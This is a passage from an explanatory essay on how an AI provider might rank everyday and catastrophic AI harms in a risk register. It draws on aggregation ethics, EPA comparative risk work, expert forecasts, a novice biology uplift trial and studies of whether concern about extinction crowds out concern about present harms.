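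Alex Voorhoeve set out a middle position in 2014. He adds up only *relevant* claims, and a smaller harm is relevant to a death if a person could reasonably refuse to suffer it in order to save a stranger's life. Most people think a person may refuse to lose a leg to save a stranger, but few would accept someone refusing to suffer a headache. On this view, enough lost legs can outweigh a death, but no number of headaches can.

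Under this view, 24 days of mild anxiety or a $500 loss would probably never outweigh a death. But both figures are averages. If 20,000 applicants each lost $50,000 and the others lost nothing, the total would still be $1 billion. Some of those applicants might lose their homes, and their claims could be relevant. A provider that agreed with Voorhoeve would need its register to show the worst losses as well as the total.

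Limited aggregation can make a ranked list impossible. Suppose that 1,000 lost hands outweigh one death and a million broken fingers outweigh 1,000 lost hands, but no number of broken fingers can outweigh a death. The hands then rank above the death, the fingers above the hands, and the death above the fingers, which no list can show. The best choice also depends on which other options are available, so adding a row to the register could reverse the order of two rows already there. Voorhoeve accepts this dependence, but a risk manager who must justify each year's ranking to auditors would find it harder to accept.

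### Four lists that stayed apart

An organisation can also rank risks separately for each kind of harm, without combining the rankings, as EPA did in the 1980s. According to EPA's *Reducing Risk* (1990), about 75 senior managers and staff compared 31 environmental problems by four kinds of harm: cancer, other harm to health, damage to ecosystems, and "welfare", which covered losses people could express in dollars. They judged only the risk that remained after the controls the law already required.

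The group that ranked health risks other than cancer for EPA's *Unfinished Business* (1987) explained in an appendix that analysts commonly counted cancer cases, treating all cancers as equivalent, and measured welfare in dollars, but had "no accepted common denominator" for other health effects. The group chose three to six representative substances for each problem and collected data on 50 in all. These substances caused 106 health effects, ranging from mild ones such as nasal irritation to serious ones such as emphysema. The group scored each effect for severity and combined the scores with estimates of how poisonous the substances were and how many people they reached.

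The group then ranked nine problems high, nine medium and seven low, left six unranked, and declined to order them more finely. By its own scoring, each group's risks were at least about 100 times larger than those in the group below. Accidental releases of toxic chemicals, the closest thing on the list to a tail risk, ranked high alongside everyday air pollution and pesticide residues on food. The evidence was thin in places. For pesticide residues, the group had studied three of the perhaps 160 chemicals that might cause concern, and it admitted that its methods were rough and "probably non-replicable".

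Using separate lists kept a problem from being overlooked because it ranked low or went unranked on one of them. The health group left global warming unranked because it thought the non-cancer effects were likely to be minimal and virtually impossible to estimate. Yet Resources' *Comparative Risk and the States* names global warming among the problems that EPA's project found most serious overall. A provider could also rank the four entries in the example on separate lists. Entries A and B would tie at the top of a list for deaths, biased hiring would lead the lists for money and rights, and manipulation would lead a list for psychological harm. In a real register with hundreds of rows, many risks would rank low on every list, and the provider could safely leave them until later.

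In 1989 EPA asked a committee of outside scientists to combine the two health lists, and to combine the ecological and welfare lists, "to the extent possible". Doing both would still have left two lists. More than 40 comparisons of this kind followed in American regions, states and cities. Konisky (2001) found in *Over a Decade of Comparative Risk Analysis* that most of them ranked risks to health, ecosystems and quality of life separately. Many then combined the results into one ranking, which was difficult because the three largely lack a common unit. New Hampshire and Athens County, Ohio, skipped the separate lists and ranked each problem's total risk in one step.

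Keeping the lists separate does not control how outsiders use them. GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, used EPA's ranking to point out that hazardous waste sites received far more attention and money than indoor air pollution, which EPA staff had judged a greater risk. The staff had declined to put everything in one unit, but their report was later used to argue for doing so. LSU Law describes it as a "cudgel" in the fight to require cost-benefit analysis for all environmental protections.

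### Sorting AI harms without measuring them

CSET's AI Harm Framework classifies harms but does not rank them. In it, Hoffmann and Frase count something as an AI harm if an identifiable person, group or thing suffered harm, or plausibly could have, and the harm would not have happened without the AI system's behaviour. They separate tangible harm, which an outsider can observe and verify, from intangible harm, such as bias or psychological distress. They also separate harm that has happened from harm that might.

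The distinction shows how far observers are likely to agree about a harm, which a single severity score hides. In one incident in CSET's data, a Scottish football club's AI camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call that an inconvenience and others would say that the referee or the fans suffered distress, but people don't disagree in this way about a broken arm.

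In the four-entry example, the framework would classify the biological attack as potential tangible harm, the deaths from health advice as actual tangible harm, and biased hiring as both tangible and intangible harm. Entry D has no clear place in the version that CSET built for the AI Incident Database, where the only intangible harms are harmful content, differential treatment and violations of rights or democratic norms. Hoffmann and Frase say that later editions may add psychological harm. They also left severity and spread for future work, so a provider could use the framework to identify the type of harm but not its size.

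In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) try to rank kinds of harm without a common unit. They used 816 expert annotations, made in March and April 2024, of incidents in the AIAAIC Repository, a public database. Each annotation names a kind of harm and a group of people affected. The researchers ranked nine groups by how serious harm to them is, from artists at the bottom to the general public at the top. A kind of harm scores close to 1 if it mostly affects groups near the top, and close to 0 if it mostly affects groups near the bottom.

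Political and economic harm scored highest at 0.85, followed by physical and psychological harm at 0.73, harm to human rights at 0.67, loss of autonomy at 0.53, and financial harm at 0.51. The researchers tested the ranking by swapping neighbouring groups up to five times, and the new rankings correlated with the original at 0.98 or higher. When they deleted 80% of the annotations at random, the top and bottom categories kept their places.

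Those tests make only small changes to the order of the groups, and the scores depend mostly on that order. Vei and colleagues chose it for illustration and invite users to supply their own. When they tried every possible order, the score for political and economic harm ranged from 0.13 to 0.86. Reversing the original order would change each score to one minus itself, which would reverse the whole ranking.

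The method also depends on numbers more than it appears to. The score is the average position of the affected groups, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Averaging positions treats each step between neighbouring groups as equal, which the order alone does not justify. The score measures only who suffers, not how badly or how often. Human rights had the largest counts in the data but only a middling score, because the method uses each group's share of a category and ignores the category's size. This is a serious omission for diffuse harms, since size is most of the problem with them.

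In the four-entry example, the attack would score 0.94 because it harms the general public, and entries B and D would tie at 0.61 because both harm users. Biased hiring would score 0.17 and come last if annotators listed the rejected applicants as "subjects" of the system, but it would score 0.72 and come second if annotators listed them as a vulnerable group.

Incident records are also incomplete. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024), which sets out the classification used in those annotations, warns that companies have little incentive to admit harms that could bring lawsuits or bad publicity. Hoffmann and Frase add that more than 99% of the reports in the AI Incident Database are English-language articles, and that the database probably favours newsworthy harms. A method that draws only on past incidents also cannot assess an attack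 that has never happened.

### Ranking by deliberation

If the ranking has to come from somebody's judgement, the provider can at least collect that judgement carefully. Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001) designed a procedure for this in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)*, after noticing that earlier rankings described risks inconsistently and that nobody had checked whether the results were valid or repeatable. Experts first define the risks, choose the attributes to compare, such as deaths, injuries and how well science understands the danger, and write a standard summary sheet for each risk. Groups of ordinary people or officials then read the sheets, discuss them and rank the risks.

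The researchers tested the procedure on an invented middle school with 22 health and safety risks. In the companion study, *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)*, Morgan, DeKay and colleagues (2001) asked 218 risk managers to rank risks at the school in two ways. In the holistic method, participants read the sheets and ranked the risks, considering each as a whole. In the multiattribute method, they judged how much each attribute mattered, and the ranking followed from those weights. Morgan and colleagues found that the two rankings agreed reasonably well, for individuals and for groups. Participants also reported being satisfied with how their groups had decided.

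Different people and groups produced similar rankings even though they did not always agree on how much each attribute mattered, so people may not need a common unit to agree on an order. But agreement is easiest when some risks are worse than others on most attributes, because then the weights hardly matter. The four entries are unusually hard to agree on because each ranks highest on a different attribute. A school also has no risk that could kill 2 million people, and professional risk managers may agree with one another more than the public would.

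The US Department of Homeland Security has tried this kind of approach on a wider range of dangers. *Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks* describes how the department prioritised cross-border threats, including terrorism, drug smuggling, disease and invasive species, which differ greatly in likelihood and size. The department sought agreement on which threats stood out from the rest, which is easier than ranking them all.

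The provider would have to decide who joins the group, and that choice could determine the ranking. Konisky reports that experts tend to rank health risks mainly by expected deaths and illness, while the public also considers whether a risk could cause a catastrophe, whether people can control it and how well scientists understand it. Experts would probably rank the biological attack and the bad health advice equally, since each has 100 expected deaths, but members of the public reading the same sheets would have several reasons to rank the attack first.

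## Comparing an estimated probability with a counted harm

A group that ranked the four entries from summary sheets would see the same figure, 100 expected deaths, for the biological attack (entry A) and the wrong health advice (entry B). After release, the provider can check entry B's figure by investigating a sample of cases and correct it every year, but it cannot do this for entry A because, as far as anyone knows, nobody has yet carried out such an attack.

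### What an empty record can show

A *base rate* is how often an event has happened in comparable past cases. Entry A has no base rate, and a record without attacks is only weak evidence that the chance of one is low. As a rule of thumb, if an event with a constant yearly chance has not happened in *n* years, statisticians can be 95% confident that the chance is below 3/*n*. The provider would need 6,000 years without an attack to rule out a yearly chance of 1 in 2,000. Chatbots have been in wide use for about four years, and by the exact calculation, four years without an attack rule out only a yearly chance above about 53%. Models also change every few months, so last year's record may not apply to this year's model.

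Evidence about entry B would arrive much faster. If investigators confirmed 100 deaths in one year, the underlying yearly average would very probably be between about 80 and 120.

Suppose experts' estimates of entry A's annual probability range from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 2,000. Its expected deaths then range from 10 to 1,000 a year, and its expected annual cost from $100 million to $10 billion. The other entries cost $1 billion each, so entry A could rank last or first depending on which expert's estimate the register uses.

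Averaging the experts' answers does not avoid the choice. If three experts say 1 in 200,000, 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 2,000, the median (the middle answer) gives 100 expected deaths. The mean, about 1 in 5,400, gives 370, about 90% of it from the highest estimate. Someone who trusts the three experts equally and ranks by expected harm should use the mean. Published forecasts are usually medians, because one extreme answer can distort a mean.

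### How far apart real estimates are

The largest attempt to put numbers on such risks is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. According to a post Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute, the 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, mostly on short-range political and economic questions. Participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another.

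The participants forecast two AI outcomes. A catastrophe meant that more than 10% of humans die within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people remain. The table gives the median answers of the AI experts and the superforecasters.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
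| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The groups' estimates differ by a factor of about 6 for catastrophe by 2100 and by a factor of 200 for extinction by 2030. Individual estimates differ far more. According to a reader's comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, the middle 90% of answers on extinction by 2100 ranged from about 1 in a million to 37%, even after leaving out seven people. That is a factor of nearly 400,000, compared with the factor of 100 assumed for entry A.

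Nobody can score forecasts for 2100 yet, which makes it hard for a provider to know which group to trust. The organisers instead rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers, and those who did this best tended to give lower risks. The top fifth of the AI experts put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 3%, compared with 12% for the AI experts as a whole, but that top fifth was only five people. People who predict other forecasters' answers well may also be little better at predicting what AI will do.

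Some of the tournament's short-range questions have since been settled, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 with known outcomes. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and accuracy was unrelated to how large a long-term risk someone had predicted. Both groups underestimated AI progress. On four tests of AI ability, superforecasters had on average given the actual results a probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. This counts somewhat in the experts' favour, but forecasting test scores well is weak evidence that someone is right about whether capable systems will kill people.

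Newer forecasts, from May and June 2026, vary widely with the assumed speed of AI progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* uses the same definition of catastrophe as the tournament. The median expert put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and at 10% if it is rapid. For catastrophe by 2030, the figures were 0.08% and 1%.

The same experts also forecast losses from cybercrime, which are already counted. Victims reported nearly $21 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025, and the median forecast for 2031 was $46 billion with slow AI progress and $70 billion with rapid progress. The forecasts for the two scenarios differ by a factor of about 1.5 for cybercrime and 12 for catastrophe by 2030. Forecasters who start from a count can disagree about the future of AI and still give similar figures.

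Experts and superforecasters also disagree less about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster a 70% chance, that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Much of their disagreement therefore seems to be about how bad an AI disaster would get.

Surveys of AI researchers produce higher figures for the worst outcomes. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18% for human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, from a survey that AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. About a tenth of those contacted replied, and worried researchers may have been more willing to answer. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the answers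 were at or below 1% and another quarter at or above 25%, and concludes that the field cannot agree on anything.

None of these questions matches entry A, which concerns one kind of attack and one provider. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* comes closer. In it, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

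Those figures cover the whole world. If one provider were responsible for a tenth of the increase, its share would be 0.12% a year, or about 1 in 830, which is above the range assumed for entry A. But the smallest epidemic in the question is a twentieth the size of entry A's, so the implied minimum is 120 expected deaths a year. The one-tenth share is invented, and a provider would have to justify its own figure.

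### What one good experiment settled

Analysts can replace some of this guesswork by testing how much a chatbot helps a beginner in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public randomised trial of this kind. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of practical experience in the relevant techniques. They assigned 77 to use leading chatbots as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The chatbots ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

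The participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The judges did not know which participants had used a chatbot.

The main test was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with chatbots did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). But the chatbot group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that a chatbot made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so a chatbot could have moderately hindered participants or helped them a lot.

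Nine successes in total are too few to show much. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but at the rates it observed, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The lack of a significant difference is therefore not proof that chatbots do not help.

Experts and superforecasters had predicted that novices would succeed 12% of the time without chatbots and 27% of the time with them. They overestimated both how often novices would succeed and how much the models would help. But forecasters in the 2022 tournament had underestimated what AI models would be able to do, so a provider cannot correct expert estimates by moving them all in one direction.

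Applying the result to entry A requires the strong assumption that the risk of an attack rises in proportion to laboratory successes. If the model adds entry A's 100 deaths a year and the uplift is 1.42, the expected number of deaths without the model is 100 ÷ 0.42, or about 238 a year. If the true uplift were 2.62, the model would add 238 × 1.62, or about 386 deaths a year. If it were 0.74, the model would prevent about 62. Entry A could therefore rank well above the other three entries or not belong on the register at all, even if the 238 is correct.

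Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate. An attack would be harder than the trial, because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one project. But users with more practice might get more help than these novices did, as might users of newer models. The newest model in the trial came out in August 2025, so a provider assessing a later one would need to allow for a larger effect.

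### Counting has gaps too

Counted harms also involve guesses. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of the chatbot's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* applies these rates to roughly 800 million weekly users, which gives 560,000 people for psychosis or mania and 1.2 million for each of the other two.

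With rates this low, small detection errors can greatly change the estimate. OpenAI says its system has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases. If the 1.2 million were the users a detector had flagged, and it wrongly flagged 1 user in 1,000, about 800,000 of those flags would be false alarms and 400,000 would be real cases. If the detector also missed half of the real cases, the true total would be 800,000. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve, and that later figures may not be comparable.

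OpenAI's figures also do not show what caused the distress. Some people already in crisis will turn to a chatbot, and the conversation may help some of them. To count these users as harmed, the provider would need to know how many would have been better off without the product. OpenAI reports that an update cut undesired replies by 65% to 80%, but that measures the model's behaviour, not whether users recovered. Even the behaviour is hard to judge, since the clinicians who rated replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

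Applying OpenAI's rate for emotional attachment to the provider's 100 million users gives 150,000 people in a given week, far fewer than the 2 million harmed in entry D (manipulative replies). The yearly number would be higher, because different people would show signs of attachment in different weeks. For the 150,000 to account for the entry's 4,000 lost healthy years, each would have to lose nearly ten healthy days. If the chatbot caused only a tenth of that loss, entry D would cost $100 million.

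Unlike entry A, entry D allows a direct experiment. The provider could give a random million users a version that discourages dependence, leave another million on the current one, and compare how both groups are doing six months later. Some people would refuse to answer the questions, and wellbeing is hard to measure, but the comparison would separate the effect of the product from the troubles people already had.

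### Ranking with ranges

The provider could record a range for every entry instead of a single figure. The ranges below are invented.

| Entry | Low | High | Main source of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Help with a biological attack | $0.1 billion | $10 billion | How likely an attack is |
| B. Wrong health advice | $0.5 billion | $2 billion | Which deaths the advice caused |
| C. Biased hiring screening | $0.8 billion | $1.25 billion | Which rejections were unfair |
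| D. Manipulative replies | $0.1 billion | $2 billion | How much distress the product caused |

A cautious rule ranks one entry above another only if the first entry's whole range is higher than the second's. All four ranges overlap, so the rule leaves the entries tied. It would still be useful in a register with hundreds of rows, because a risk that costs between $1 million and $20 million ranks below all four whichever expert is right. The provider could then set aside the small risks without claiming to know the order of the large ones.

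A worst-case rule ranks every entry. In its purest form, it ignores probability and compares only the worst outcomes, so the attack comes first at a probability of 1 in 20,000 and would still come first at 1 in a trillion. A milder form compares the high ends of the ranges, which puts entry A first at $10 billion, B and D tied for second, and C last.

Another option is to minimise *regret*, the gap between what a decision achieves and what the best decision would have achieved. Suppose the provider can remove only one entry. If it removes A and the low estimate is right, it may have saved $0.1 billion when it could have saved $2 billion, a regret of $1.9 billion. If it removes any other entry, its regret could exceed $9 billion, so minimising regret means choosing A.

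Both rules depend heavily on the most worried expert. If that person left the panel and the highest estimate for A fell to 1 in 13,000, the top of A's range would be about $1.5 billion. Ranking by high ends would then put A third, and the regret rule would switch to biased hiring (entry C), whose harm is the best known, because the most the provider could lose by choosing it is $1.2 billion. A provider that uses either rule should therefore decide who sits on the panel, and how to treat outlying answers, before it sees the estimates.

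### When the largest disasters dominate the average

The ranges allow for doubt about whether an attack happens, but they fix its death toll at 2 million. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009, writing about climate change, that doubt about the size of the worst outcomes can matter more than anything else in a calculation. He reasoned that scientists have few or no observations of extreme outcomes, so they have to estimate how widely outcomes vary as well as the average. That extra uncertainty gives the distribution a *fat tail*, in which the chance of a harm shrinks slowly as its size grows. If the losses grow faster than the chances shrink, the expected loss has no limit, and a society that followed the calculation would give up almost everything to avoid the risk.

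Critics, including the economist William Nordhaus, replied that the result depends on extreme assumptions about how much people would sacrifice to avoid a tiny chance of total ruin. Capping the loss makes the answer finite but dependent on the cap. The cap for entry A is at least easy to find, since an epidemic cannot kill more than the 8 billion people alive.

Suppose an attack would kill at least 2 million people, rather than exactly 2 million, and the chance of an attack stays at 1 in 20,000. If epidemics ten times as deadly are a hundred times rarer, the expected toll doubles from 100 to 200 deaths a year. If they are only ten times rarer, each tenfold step in size adds about 230 expected deaths, and the total is about 930 with the toll capped at 8 billion. Entry A would then cost $9.3 billion and rank far above the others. This calculation gives every death the same weight, so it does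 not rely on catastrophe aversion.

Nobody has the data to determine which slope is right, and the two differ by a factor of nearly five. Entry B has a much thinner tail as long as users' mistakes are independent of each other. One bad update could give millions of people the same dangerous advice, but the provider would have a good chance of noticing and could withdraw the update. Weitzman's argument is therefore a reason to ask, for every row, how much worse than expected the harm could get before somebody stopped it.

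### What a study would be worth

Before ranking the risks, the provider can ask which missing fact would most improve its decision. Decision theorists call the expected improvement the *value of information*. It depends on how likely the new fact is to change what the provider does and how much that change would help.

Suppose the provider can remove one entry this year. It thinks there is a 1 in 11 chance that the attack has a probability of 1 in 2,000, and a 10 in 11 chance that the figure is 1 in 200,000. The average is exactly 1 in 20,000, so entry A still costs an expected $1 billion and the provider may as well pick at random. If a perfect study told it the true figure, it would remove A and save $10 billion in the bad case, and otherwise remove another entry and save $1 billion:

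(1/11 × $10 billion) + (10/11 × $1 billion) ≈ $1.82 billion

If the study were perfect, it would be worth about $820 million, the difference from $1 billion. A more realistic study that gave the right answer 80% of the time would be worth about $490 million. A perfect study of entry D, whose cost is either $0.1 billion or $2 billion with an average of $1 billion, would be worth about $470 million. The last two studies are worth almost the same, but the random comparison of chatbot versions would probably be cheaper and more reliable than any study of would-be attackers.

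Findings from studies of biological risk might also help an attacker, a danger that product experiments mostly avoid. The 2022 tournament left questions about engineered and natural pathogens out of its main rounds because its funders worried about this, and the organisers asked those questions later in a separate survey.

Information is not useful to a decision it would not change. Hadshar reports that experts and superforecasters in the tournament both gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risks, although their estimates of those risks were far apart. A study that settled the probability would not have changed how either group spent the money. A provider that would make the same choice at every probability in entry A's range should act without debating the number further. A provider whose choice between a stronger filter and an audit of its hiring software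 depends on the number has a reason to find out more, unless the delay leaves people exposed to a risk it could have reduced that year.

### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

Many people distrust expected harm when the probability is a guess, because the size of the imagined disaster can determine the result. Philosophers call the extreme case *Pascal's mugging*, in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an immense reward tomorrow. However little you believe him, he can always name a reward large enough to make giving him the wallet seem worthwhile.

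A register is open to the same trick. Suppose someone adds an entry for human extinction caused by the provider's chatbot, with a yearly chance of 1 in 10 million. The expected toll would be 800 deaths, or $8 billion, eight times the cost of any other entry. If the chance were 1 in 10 billion, the entry would cost $8 million and rank last. No evidence favors one figure over the other, so the ranking would depend on an arbitrary choice of probability. With the higher figure, the rejected applicants in entry C would lose their claim on the budget because of an estimate that nobody could check.

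Supporters of ranking by expected harm can reply that the forecasts in dispute are not tiny. The tournament's superforecasters, the less worried group, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13%. Spread evenly over the years, that is about 1 in 3,600 a year. Since the catastrophe would kill at least 800 million people, the expected toll is more than 200,000 deaths a year. Safety regulators deal with probabilities well within this range, so someone who finds the estimate too high has to argue against the estimate itself. The reply is weaker for a single provider's share of the risk, which could be far smaller.

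The provider could ignore every probability below a cut-off, such as 1 in 10 million. This would stop the mugger, but a provider could evade the cut-off by splitting an entry into smaller ones, just as it could evade a cap on large accidents. A better defence is to lower the probability as the claimed harm grows, unless the claim comes with evidence. An expert who multiplies the death toll by ten without giving a reason should also have to divide the probability by ten, which leaves the entry's expected harm unchanged.

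A more basic complaint is that some of these claims cannot be tested. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, says scientific claims have to be falsifiable so that people can "prove or disprove them". Researchers cannot run an experiment on human extinction, but they can test some of the steps that would lead to it, as Hong and colleagues did in the laboratory.

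The provider could allow a guessed probability in the ranking only if whoever proposes the entry writes down the steps to the harm and names at least one result that would lower the estimate. Entry A would qualify, because a larger trial in which current chatbots gave novices no help would be a reason to reduce its probability. The extinction entry would stay on the register without a rank until its author could name such a result. This rule would sometimes leave a real danger unranked because nobody had yet found a way to test it, so the provider would need to review unranked entries separately.

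## Does one kind of risk crowd out the other?

Reviewing the provider's unranked entries takes time, which may come out of work on the ranked ones. *Crowding out* happens when attention, money or rules given to one kind of risk reduce what the other kind gets. People who work on everyday harms and people who work on catastrophes have accused each other of causing it.

### The charge in both directions

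The better-known charge is that attention to speculative disasters displaces attention to documented harm. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The editors of *Nature* soon objected that "[f]earmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and argues against. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased software, argued that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones diverts money and lawmakers' time. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords thought that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, although it did not rule out a catastrophe.

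The opposite concern is that a constant stream of everyday problems will keep delaying preparation for a catastrophe. OpenAI relied on a version of this argument when it set a high bar for its list of severe risks. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety rules for advanced models made a related complaint about the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises those models. In a statement published with the Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they wrote that the Office's staff constantly face urgent deadlines, so "it is nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier". Urgent deadlines differ from everyday harms, but they would delay work on entry A (the biological attack) in the same way.

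One kind of risk could crowd out the other if frightening headlines shift public attention, if a manager moves money and staff from one team to another, or if a rule defines the risks it covers in a way that leaves one kind out. Each of these needs its own evidence, because the public can worry about both kinds of risk while a regulator acts on only one.

### What headlines did to people's worries

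The main evidence on public attention comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one study.

Hoes and Gilardi had some participants read five headlines, each with its opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

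Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. In one question, which the researchers called capability, participants rated how likely AI was to cause an outcome or be capable of causing it. Because that wording mixes two ideas, the researchers also asked in Studies 2 and 3 how likely the outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be.

Reading headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3, on a five-point scale. If the headlines distracted people from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen.

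| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Capability, 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The figures are the changes linked to reading the existential headlines, and a dash means the article gives no figure. Most of the changes were increases, but only the 0.18 in Study 1 was statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the large number of hypotheses they tested.

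The fall of 0.42 in Study 2 is the only sign of distraction. Its adjusted p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Study 3 was larger and did not reproduce the fall. Its coefficient and p-value imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall of 0.42. However, Study 3 had no British participants, so it could not have detected an effect limited to Britain.

Participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and AI as more capable of causing them, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the impact of the two about equally. In the University of Zurich press release about the work, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. That statement is more careful than the article's title and fits the mixed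 result in Study 2 better.

### What a survey cannot show about institutions

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes further than the finding supports when it concludes that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Participants in these experiments could give every risk the highest rating, because worrying about one did not use up anything needed for another. The provider's safety staff, however, have limited hours, and time they spend on biological misuse is not available for biased hiring.

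*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, counts the result as evidence against distraction in individual people, but leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. A minister's agenda depends on a few advisers, lobbyists and colleagues, none of whom the experiments sampled. The participants also read five headlines in one sitting, whereas officials may hear the same warnings for years.

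The article also tests for crowding out in only one direction. It does not test whether headlines about bias and job losses make people worry less about a catastrophe, which someone responsible for entry A would want to know.

### When people have to choose

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) did force a choice. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. The aim was to find which messages would make people sign a petition or contact a representative.

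Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, the theme closest to entry A, had a modest effect. Existential risk scored lowest overall and came last or second to last in most groups, although it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The everyday harms in this test drew more public attention than the catastrophe, which makes it less likely that talk of extinction has pushed them out of the public's mind. The result also gives some support to the opposite charge, that everyday harms crowd out catastrophic ones, because an official who responds to petitions would hear much more about jobs than about pathogens. But some message has to come last in a forced ranking, so a low place does not show that concern about jobs reduced concern about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues note that around 60% of people in various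 polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI, about the same as the 57% in their own five-country survey who were concerned about jobs. People seem to worry about both risks and to act on the one closer to their own lives.

Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigners who want stronger rules against the worst risks. They hope that pressure over jobs and children will create demand for such rules, so that everyday harms will draw attention towards catastrophic ones. Their evidence includes Google searches for "AI regulation", which stayed near zero until late August 2025 and then rose when newspapers reported suicides linked to chatbots. The rise shows that a concrete harm can interest people in regulation, but the resulting law might not cover biological weapons. A law on children's use of chatbots, for example, could pass without mentioning them.

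Search data also give little support to the fear that attention to extinction risk displaced attention to everyday harms. Between the months before the extinction warnings of spring 2023 and the months after, searches for "algorithmic bias" rose by about half a standard deviation and searches for "AI ethics" by a full standard deviation. In a simple statistical model of the same data, a rise in interest in existential risk was associated with slightly less interest in copyright and slightly more in the Algorithmic Justice League, and most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The model controls for general interest in AI but assumes that no other hidden cause links the searches, which is a strong assumption for a year when AI was constantly in the news.

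### Attention inside governments

In 2023, governments' attention shifted toward AI's existential risks more than the public's did. *Big bang, low bar* notes that these risks came up in the White House, in 10 Downing Street and in a speech to the European Parliament. Trippenbach and colleagues found that public searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low over the same period. A survey of the public would therefore have missed much of the shift.

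Officials used that attention in different ways. At Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said they did not mean to minimise bias or misinformation, but that existing national and international processes were better suited to handling them. The White House's executive order on AI, issued a few days earlier, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as severe risks.

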